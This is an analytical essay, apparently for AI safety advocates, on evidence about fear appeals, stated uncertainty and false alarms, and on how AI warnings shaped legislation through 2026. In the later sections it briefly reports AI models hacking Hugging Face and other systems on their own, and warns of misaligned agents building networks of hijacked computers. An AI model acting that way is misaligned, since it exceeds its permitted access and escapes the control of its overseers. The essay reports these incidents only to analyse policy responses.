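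What people say also differs from what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal. As far as the researchers could tell, equal shares of both groups then got vaccinated.

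Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Their conclusion is about averages for whole categories of message, and fear appeals do sometimes backfire in single experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, advised against using fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She thought training people in the skills they needed would usually work better.

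### The climate experiments of 2011

People who think dire warnings backfire often cite *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), which reported two small experiments. Feinberg and Willer theorized that many people need to believe the world is just, and that they protect this belief by doubting news that global warming will ruin innocent lives.

In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates rated statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice" and then read an article on global warming. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, all the articles opened with similar factual data, but half ended with apocalyptic warnings and half with possible solutions. Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that readers of the apocalyptic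 version became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Strong believers in a just world who read about solutions became less sceptical.

In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change how much people believed in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* explains that they had 45 volunteers unscramble sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences that denied it. Those nudged towards belief in a just world then expressed more doubt about climate change.

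Samples this small often produce effects that larger ones fail to confirm. Willer and Feinberg came to share this worry. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) said the original experiments were too small to detect a realistic effect reliably, and proposed replications with 6,860 participants. They also gave a narrower account of the 2011 finding, in which both articles were dire and only the one without a solution increased scepticism among strong believers in a just world. If so, even the original result is better evidence for including a remedy than for avoiding fear. The pooled health experiments also suggest including a remedy.

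Other famous climate messages have done poorly when retested. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports five replications with 3,216 people, which found limited evidence for three highly cited strategies. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six had statistically significant effects. An advocate who wants to know whether an AI message works would do better to test it than to rely on a well-known result from another field.

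### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and replies that people can care about both kinds of risk. An experiment can test whether they do.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms, such as biased systems. Participants were generally much more worried about the immediate harms.

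This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that worrying about extinction makes a person worry less about bias. But the participants could worry about as many things as they liked, while a committee has a limited number of hearings and a budget office has a fixed sum. One subject can displace another in those institutions even if nobody's concern has fallen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not show how such narratives affect institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

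People can worry about a risk without supporting a remedy. A person can become more worried about extinction after reading a set of headlines and still think that CAISI has enough money. For the budget request, a more useful experiment would vary both the threat and the price and ask participants how much they would spend.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty reduces people's trust. The experiments suggest that giving a numerical range reduces trust very little, while a vague admission of uncertainty reduces it somewhat more.

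van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text came in three versions:

- a single figure of 1,484,000
- the same figure with a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"
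- the same figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and it "could be somewhat higher or lower"

Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale with the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Trust in the writers of the report was about the same with the single figure (4.55) and the range (4.58), but lower with the verbal statement (4.19).

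In the pooled results of all four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number slightly (*d* = −0.15) and the verbal statement reduced it considerably (−0.55). The range had no distinguishable effect on trust in the source (−0.03), but the verbal statement reduced it (−0.21).

In the third experiment, the official figure was a 116,000 fall in unemployment, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers' trust in the number didn't drop when they saw both the central figure and the range, but it did when they saw the range alone. So an advocate who has a defensible central estimate should print it next to the range. The words "estimated" and "around" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't take them as a sign of uncertainty either, so they are not an honest substitute for a range.

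The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a subject on which British opinion is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less in every version, but the range did not affect them differently from anyone else. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety advocates, whose audiences also already have opinions.

van der Bles and colleagues then tried the idea on the live BBC News website. Readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent, the same rate with the word "estimated", or an estimated rate with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. The 1,531 who answered a short survey noticed the uncertainty in the range, but it did not significantly lower their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These were volunteers who already thought well of the statisticians, and few AI safety groups can count on that.

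Unemployment figures describe the present, whereas most AI threat estimates describe the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this difference. Its first study, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries, used an estimate that 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies would need hospital care. One version added a range of 10 to 34 per cent, and another added a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust in the source, and the reduction was very small.

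In the second study, 2,309 British participants read either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Participants thought the forecast was more uncertain than the current figure, but adding the range did not significantly reduce trust in the numbers or their source. The verbal statement again reduced trust in the numbers.

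Experiments disagree about whether stating uncertainty raises or lowers trust in scientists. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which giving people a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced their general trust in scientists. *Acknowledging Uncertainty Impacts Public Acceptance of Climate Scientists' Predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested predictions about sea-level rise on a national sample of Americans. Adding both a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of the message, compared with a prediction that had neither, but adding only the worst case did not.

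This last comparison is the most relevant to AI safety groups, who tend to give only the worst case. But the benefit disappeared when the scientists also acknowledged that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. Most honest statements about AI catastrophe would need a similar acknowledgement.

The uncertainty in all these experiments was also much easier to measure or check than the uncertainty about AI. A statistician can calculate the error in an unemployment survey, and anyone can check a forecast of deaths a week later. An elicited probability of extinction has no survey data behind it, and people doubt whether anyone's judgement on the subject is worth much. Kerr and colleagues call doubt about the evidence behind a number "indirect" uncertainty and deliberately left it out. Their results therefore don't show that a p(doom) of "between 1 and 50 per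 cent" will be well received. They apply more directly to estimates of a programme's cost or the share of tests that a model passes.

Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had never considered that a figure might be uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they learn that it is. An advocate who leaves out the range keeps a little unwarranted trust in the number, but risks losing more if an opponent supplies the range.

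### Do false alarms reduce later response?

Tornado warnings are the best place to study false alarms, because forecasters issue many warnings and the outcome is soon known. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of local tornado warnings that were false alarms. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more where that share was one standard deviation higher. This was a statistical analysis of records, not an experiment. It adjusted for other causes of casualties, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in unrecorded ways, and the records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

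Later surveys had conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such relationship. In that survey, people who thought false alarms were more common even said they were more likely to take shelter.

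In both surveys, people's impressions of how often the warnings are wrong didn't match the actual rate in their county. If false alarms make people less responsive to warnings, it is apparently not because people accurately track how often they happen.

Deaths are a better measure of behaviour than questionnaire answers, which is a reason to give Simmons and Sutter more weight. But Lim and her colleagues looked for the effect directly in a large sample and did not find it. False alarms probably reduce the public's response by some uncertain amount, but none of this evidence suggests that people stop listening after one or two mistakes.

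*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but the penalty was much larger if untreated roads froze. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Slightly reducing these false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Participants who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

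The road-salting game differs greatly from a debate on AI, but the reason for its result probably applies to AI warnings too. A warning of ice with no probability sounds like a prediction that ice will form, so it looks wrong after a mild night, while "a 30 per cent chance of ice" still looks reasonable.

### The false-alarm sum

Suppose a disaster would cost 100 times as much as the precaution that prevents it. Taking the precaution 100 times would cost as much as the disaster, so people break even with 99 false alarms for each true one and come out ahead with fewer. A warning is therefore worth heeding whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. Most such warnings can be false, as with the river authority's flood warnings, so a single false one is no reason for embarrassment.

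The precaution has to work, however. If it prevents only half of the damage, the limit falls from 99 false alarms to 49.

The audience also has to keep listening. Assume that each false alarm cuts its response by 2 per cent of whatever remains. The 2 per cent is an assumption chosen for illustration, and none of the tornado studies measured it. After 50 false alarms the remaining response is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, or about 36 per cent.

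This also changes the number of false alarms worth bearing. Let the disaster arrive after *n* false alarms, and let an audience at 36 per cent response pay 36 per cent of the cost of the precaution and get 36 per cent of the protection. Measured in precautions, the benefit is 100 × 0.98^*n*, and the total cost is 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² and so on up to 0.98^*n*. The cost overtakes the benefit after 54 false alarms, not 99. Other assumptions give other limits:

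| Response lost per false alarm (assumed) | Response left after 50 | False alarms worth bearing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99 |
| 1% | 61% | 68 |
| 2% | 36% | 54 |
| 5% | 8% | 34 |

Even the bottom row leaves room for 34 mistakes, so the sum still favours warning early and fairly often.

The same calculation weakens the argument that extinction is so bad that any number of false alarms would be acceptable. If the disaster cost a million times as much as the precaution and people never stopped acting on warnings, 999,999 false alarms would be worth bearing. If each false alarm loses 2 per cent of the remaining audience, the limit is 490. Raising the disaster's cost from 100 times to a million times that of the precaution raises the limit only about ninefold, because after hundreds of false alarms hardly anyone is acting on the warnings.

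The model is crude. Trust never recovers in it, although an accurate warning would presumably restore some. It treats each alarm as a separate event, but a law passed after a false alarm about AI can go on costing money for years. It also leaves out people who stop listening to one group's warnings because of another group's mistakes.

It also does not distinguish a careful forecaster with bad luck from someone who exaggerates, which stated probabilities make possible if there are enough warnings. Suppose a group issues ten unrelated warnings, each giving a 10 per cent chance of harm, and no harm occurs. If the group's odds were right, this would happen about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10), so it is hardly evidence against them. If 50 such warnings pass without harm, the figure is about 0.5 per cent, and the group has almost certainly overstated the risk.

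### Do legislators respond like the public?

None of the experiments on fear, ranges or false alarms described so far tested legislators. Legislators have staff who check claims, hear from lobbyists who dispute those claims, and belong to parties that tell them how to vote. A *d* of 0.29 for students who have just read a leaflet is no basis for estimating how many votes an AI bill would gain.

But wording does affect them. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common errors. For example, their willingness to take a risk depended heavily on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or as losses.

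In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI and others offered expert information. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information. This is useful to know when writing a first email, but a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and a staff member may have been the one who clicked.

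The best evidence that officials act on a remedy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told randomly selected mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters, and this did not require frightening the mayors. But the letters were cheap, brought in money and had already worked in trials, and few AI safety proposals have all three advantages.

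The finding that efficacy statements help is probably the one from experiments on the public that applies best to legislators, since a legislator has to be able to explain what a bill would do. The finding that a numerical range does little harm probably applies to them too, at least for budget figures, which legislators and their staff read every day.

False alarms are likely to do more harm in Congress than in a tornado-prone county. The county's residents don't know how often the sirens have been wrong, but the senators who scoffed at the 1978 flu request remembered an earlier false alarm. An AI company that opposes a bill can also pay someone to count the false alarms among the old warnings of the bill's sponsors.

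## What strong AI warnings have achieved with lawmakers

Researchers have run few experiments on legislators, so the best evidence about AI warnings is what governments did after each one. Several voluntary agreements, an executive order and a few state laws have followed strong warnings since 2019. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models.

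### GPT-2 and the warnings of 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user typed in. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, so it released only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It asked governments only to consider monitoring the progress and effects of such systems. Headlines nevertheless described GPT-2 as an AI that was "too dangerous to release".

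No law followed. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and when it published the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People remember the headline, and those who dismiss AI warnings still bring up GPT-2. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible.

The warnings of 2023 were much stronger and came from more people. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down AI development. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and the one-sentence extinction statement came out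 on 30 May.

No leading company paused. The extinction statement called only for governments to treat the risk as a priority, and to some extent they did. In July seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and both Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models.

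President Trump could revoke the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 because Congress had not put its requirements into law. The American institute survived as CAISI, the office for which IFP wants $84 million. It is probably the most durable American result of that year's alarm.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the extinction statement. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a major topic, and the White House had called in the heads of the leading companies on 4 May, before the statement appeared. The statement probably made it easier for officials to take the subject seriously, but it proposed no specific measures, so it can't explain the details of what they did.

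### SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the most prominent American attempt until then to impose binding duties in response to these fears. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. They argued that advanced models might soon help someone kill large numbers of people or cripple infrastructure. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

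| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch off the models it controls | No such duty |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | No audit; developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
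| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Employees who raise concerns | Legal protection | Legal protection |

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so the message doesn't support the idea that alarming language sank SB 1047. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, even if nobody used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Either Newsom changed his mind about the threshold or it was never his main objection.

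The duties changed more than the threshold did. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether a developer had been careful enough. A company can comply with most of SB 53 by publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks and following it. Many leading companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such plans, so they lost little by accepting the new law.

The framing also changed, though not always toward calmer language. SB 53 has "transparency" in its title where SB 1047 had "safe and secure innovation". But SB 53 is the one that uses the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Its list of causes includes a model evading its developer's control. Neither bill depended on a claim about extinction.

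Newsom also had an expert report to draw on the second time. After the veto he sought help from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the three led a group that published its findings in June 2025. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. It did not dismiss the extreme risks, and pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

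*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the resulting approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The law is partly meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing information that later laws can use. Cuéllar, who helped design the policy, also worked on this Carnegie study, so it isn't a detached assessment.

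Wording alone can't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law. SB 53 imposed lighter duties, the governor had by then received a report he commissioned, and Anthropic endorsed the bill after giving SB 1047 only lukewarm support. The U.S. Senate also voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which left California free to act. To isolate the effect of wording, Wiener would have had to send the same governor a bill with SB 1047's duties in SB 53's language.

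### September 2026

The next major warning came after a summer of incidents. In July, an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own, and within a few weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI tools had also carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, the automation of AI development.

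On Tuesday 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI smarter than any human. He claimed that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Free Press Journal reports in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* that he hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

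Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), responded the next day. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he later described the risk from existing models as low. Asked about the 10 per cent on the BBC's *Newsnight*, Hinton called it "not unreasonable", according to Prospect.

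Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the resignation got orders of magnitude more coverage than the summer's hacks, which made only a few headlines. This is their impression, not a count of articles, but it is easy to believe because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

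Hinton, Yudkowsky and others had been making claims similar to Coxon's for years, so the content of his warning can't explain its reach. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest two things had changed. AI safety researchers were already frustrated that the hacks had not drawn wide attention, so they rushed to talk to the press once there was a story. The public also learned that many executives thought catastrophe quite likely and were building the technology anyway. Coxon's resignation was itself a kind of evidence, since he could have kept his job by staying quiet.

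Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. His threat estimate was more specific than Coxon's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, powerful AI agents with the wrong goals could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

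Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Those countries' governments would then try to reach agreement with others, including China's. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly expressed support.

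President Trump rejected the idea within days. He wrote that all AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President", and argued that regulation would help China, because "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" GZERO Media reports that Chinese statements criticised American "fearmongering". Congress was no closer to acting. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus there a week after the resignation, and Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the November elections had essentially gone.

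Yet at the end of the month Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does nothing to slow development, and its audits are a weaker version of Amodei's first step because each company hires its own auditors.

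The companies later set their first deadlines. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

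### Congress and the states by December

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and stronger AI bills soon appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve.
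- **The MONITOR Act**, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. They also point out that most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months, a very long wait for anyone who believes Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months.

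Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), lawmakers still disagreed about which core ideas should become law, whether to override state laws and whether to create a new Senate committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. These are signs of interest, though joining a caucus requires little commitment.

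States have gone further in enacting laws. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in November voters also passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Those votes probably had more to do with electricity bills, water and land than with Coxon's writing.

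### Did the warnings or the incidents do it?

Coxon resigned only about two months after the break-ins began to come to light. Both events pushed governments in the same direction, so dividing the credit between them is partly guesswork.

Amodei and Coxon both gave much of the credit to the incidents. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Coxon wrote that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between American companies more viable. Amodei had an obvious reason not to credit an employee who had just quit in protest, but Coxon had no such reason to play down his own influence.

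The timing suggests that the warnings did more than the break-ins to bring about the White House accord. The break-ins became public in July and led to nothing like the accord, which came three weeks after the resignation. But some activity in Congress began before either event. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to have a framework for managing risk.

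The content of the measures also suggests that lawmakers were responding to the incidents. Under the accord, companies will set up controls to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" for use in a breach. These measures would make little sense as a response to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Measures that would suit a threat of that size, such as Sanders's ban and the speed limits in the SAFE draft, remained proposals.

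Most plausibly, the warnings got the subject onto the agenda and the incidents largely determined what officials did about it. If so, Coxon's posts would have achieved much less had there been no break-ins that year, though the break-ins might have remained technology news without Coxon's warnings.

By December, other causes were also contributing to the bills. Democrats, for example, were about to control the committees.

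### The case for saying it plainly

MIRI holds that people who expect a catastrophe should say so and ask for what they think would prevent it. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI worldwide, and chose to say this bluntly rather than lead with milder requests. The reasoning is that if a group believes everyone may die but asks only for better incident reports, a legislator can reasonably conclude that incident reports can handle the danger.

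Coxon also complained that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Such hedging gives lawmakers a false picture of what the experts believe.

Supporters of plain speech can point to September, when a blunt claim about death reached more people in one night than the summer's technical disclosures had in two months, and the bills that followed were stronger than earlier ones. A September AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In December a new group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign to halt all development of the most advanced models. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws.

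Some on this side have criticized Amodei's more careful approach. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation. In it, Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices people make and could be made very small with the right ones. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". A senator who reads that the risk can be very small may well decide that the companies are already managing it.

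The usual objection to plain alarm is that it is crying wolf. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant who took extinction seriously feared that if no catastrophe had happened by 2028, the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the real danger was approaching and the public most needed to listen. Some replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would call the warnings foolish. Others thought that impressive and mostly harmless products would make the public feel that the doomsayers had been wrong.

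So far the first reply looks more accurate. More than three years after the 2023 extinction statement, its signatories are not widely ridiculed, and governments take their subject more seriously than before. But circumstances have favoured that reply, because AI advanced quickly and then misbehaved in public. If progress had stalled in 2024, the signatories might have been ridiculed as feared. Coxon's warning will be easier to check than the 2023 statement because it gives a date, the end of the decade.

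### The case for a broader message

Narayanan and Kapoor think that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that these warnings make good policy harder to get. They agree with the people giving the warnings that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes, but disagree about which catastrophes to focus on. They think AI makes existing dangers such as cyberattacks and pandemics worse, and that the remedy is to strengthen society's defences against them.

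In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that centring policy on extinction narrows the coalition. She cites a review she did with Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. Software security experts and safety engineers have much to offer lawmakers, she writes, but are less likely to join a campaign that treats their work as secondary. Societies can agree that a self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if they never agree on the probability of extinction.

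The review shows that the field is broader than the headlines suggest. It doesn't show how lawmakers respond to either kind of message, and her essay gives no example of a bill that failed because its supporters talked about extinction. She does respond to the objection that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligence, arguing that aircraft safety also grew step by step from simple inspections. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because engineers learned from crashes and nobody could learn from an extinction. She also responds to the claim that warning of extinction focuses attention and funding, replying that this focus does harm once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

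Other critics say the warnings are too vague to act on. When pressed on how AI would end humanity, Coxon mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media considers these dangers serious but well short of the end of civilisation, and suggests that people worried about p(doom) would do better to warn about bioweapons and cyberattacks directly. Prospect reports that Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that building rules around "a future fantasy" would mean losing sight of where power lies today.

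The displacement argument seems strongest when it is about what politicians remember. It holds that a legislator who hears about ten AI risks in a meeting will remember two or three, and that extinction will be one of them, taking the place of a risk such as biased mortgage decisions. The experiment on news headlines did not test whether this happens.

Government action after the two biggest alarms gives this argument little support. Biden's 2023 order covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. After September 2026, Crowell & Moring expected the new Congress to take up data centers, jobs and civil rights alongside the safety of advanced models. Smaller subjects may still have lost hearings or staff time, which a list of priorities would not show.

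The broad approach also has a poor record. The pandemic reports were neglected, so supporters of plain alarm can fairly ask why measured warnings about AI and disease, or AI and hacking, would do better. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that extinction warnings haven't led to much binding law either.

They also warn AI researchers not to overestimate how much the public cares. In Gallup polls, only about half a per cent of people name AI or computers as the most important issue. The November exit poll doesn't contradict this, because people can say a subject matters when asked about it without ever raising it themselves.

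### Could alarm speed up the race?

Palladium published a different objection, that alarm persuades its audience of the wrong thing. A government that comes to believe AI will decide the future may try to build it first, probably for military use. Similarly, in business, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of the danger but also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Many people in AI safety avoided publicity for years because they feared it would encourage others to build AI.

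Trump's response to Amodei fits the objection well, but he already wanted to beat China at AI before Coxon was well known, and three weeks after the resignation he accepted at least some voluntary controls. The objection is also weaker now than it was in 2014, because every large government already knows that AI is powerful and advocates can no longer keep that from them by staying quiet.

### What the remedy requires

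Much of this dispute is about which remedy people want. The break-ins are reason enough to support incident reporting or independent audits, even for people who don't believe AI could cause extinction. A group that asks only for those measures can leave extinction out of its briefing without misleading anyone, provided it answers honestly when asked. But Sanders has to make and defend the claim about extinction to justify a permanent ban on superintelligence, because hacking and fraud would hardly be reason enough to give up its benefits forever.

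The vote count favors smaller requests. By the December count, Democrats would have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework from March, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not catastrophe. However, the SAFE draft, the strongest of the three main bills, was the only one with a Republican sponsor in early December.

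## Stating how likely a catastrophe is

Legislators who hear that AI could cause human extinction will ask how likely that is. The usual answer is a p(doom), often 10 per cent. People who repeat that figure rarely say what period it covers, what conditions it assumes or who estimated it.

### Where a probability can come from

People can estimate a probability by counting past cases, calculating from a causal model with tested parts, or asking others for their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call these inductive, deductive and subjective estimates. They think a forecaster has basically no other way to convince a sceptic.

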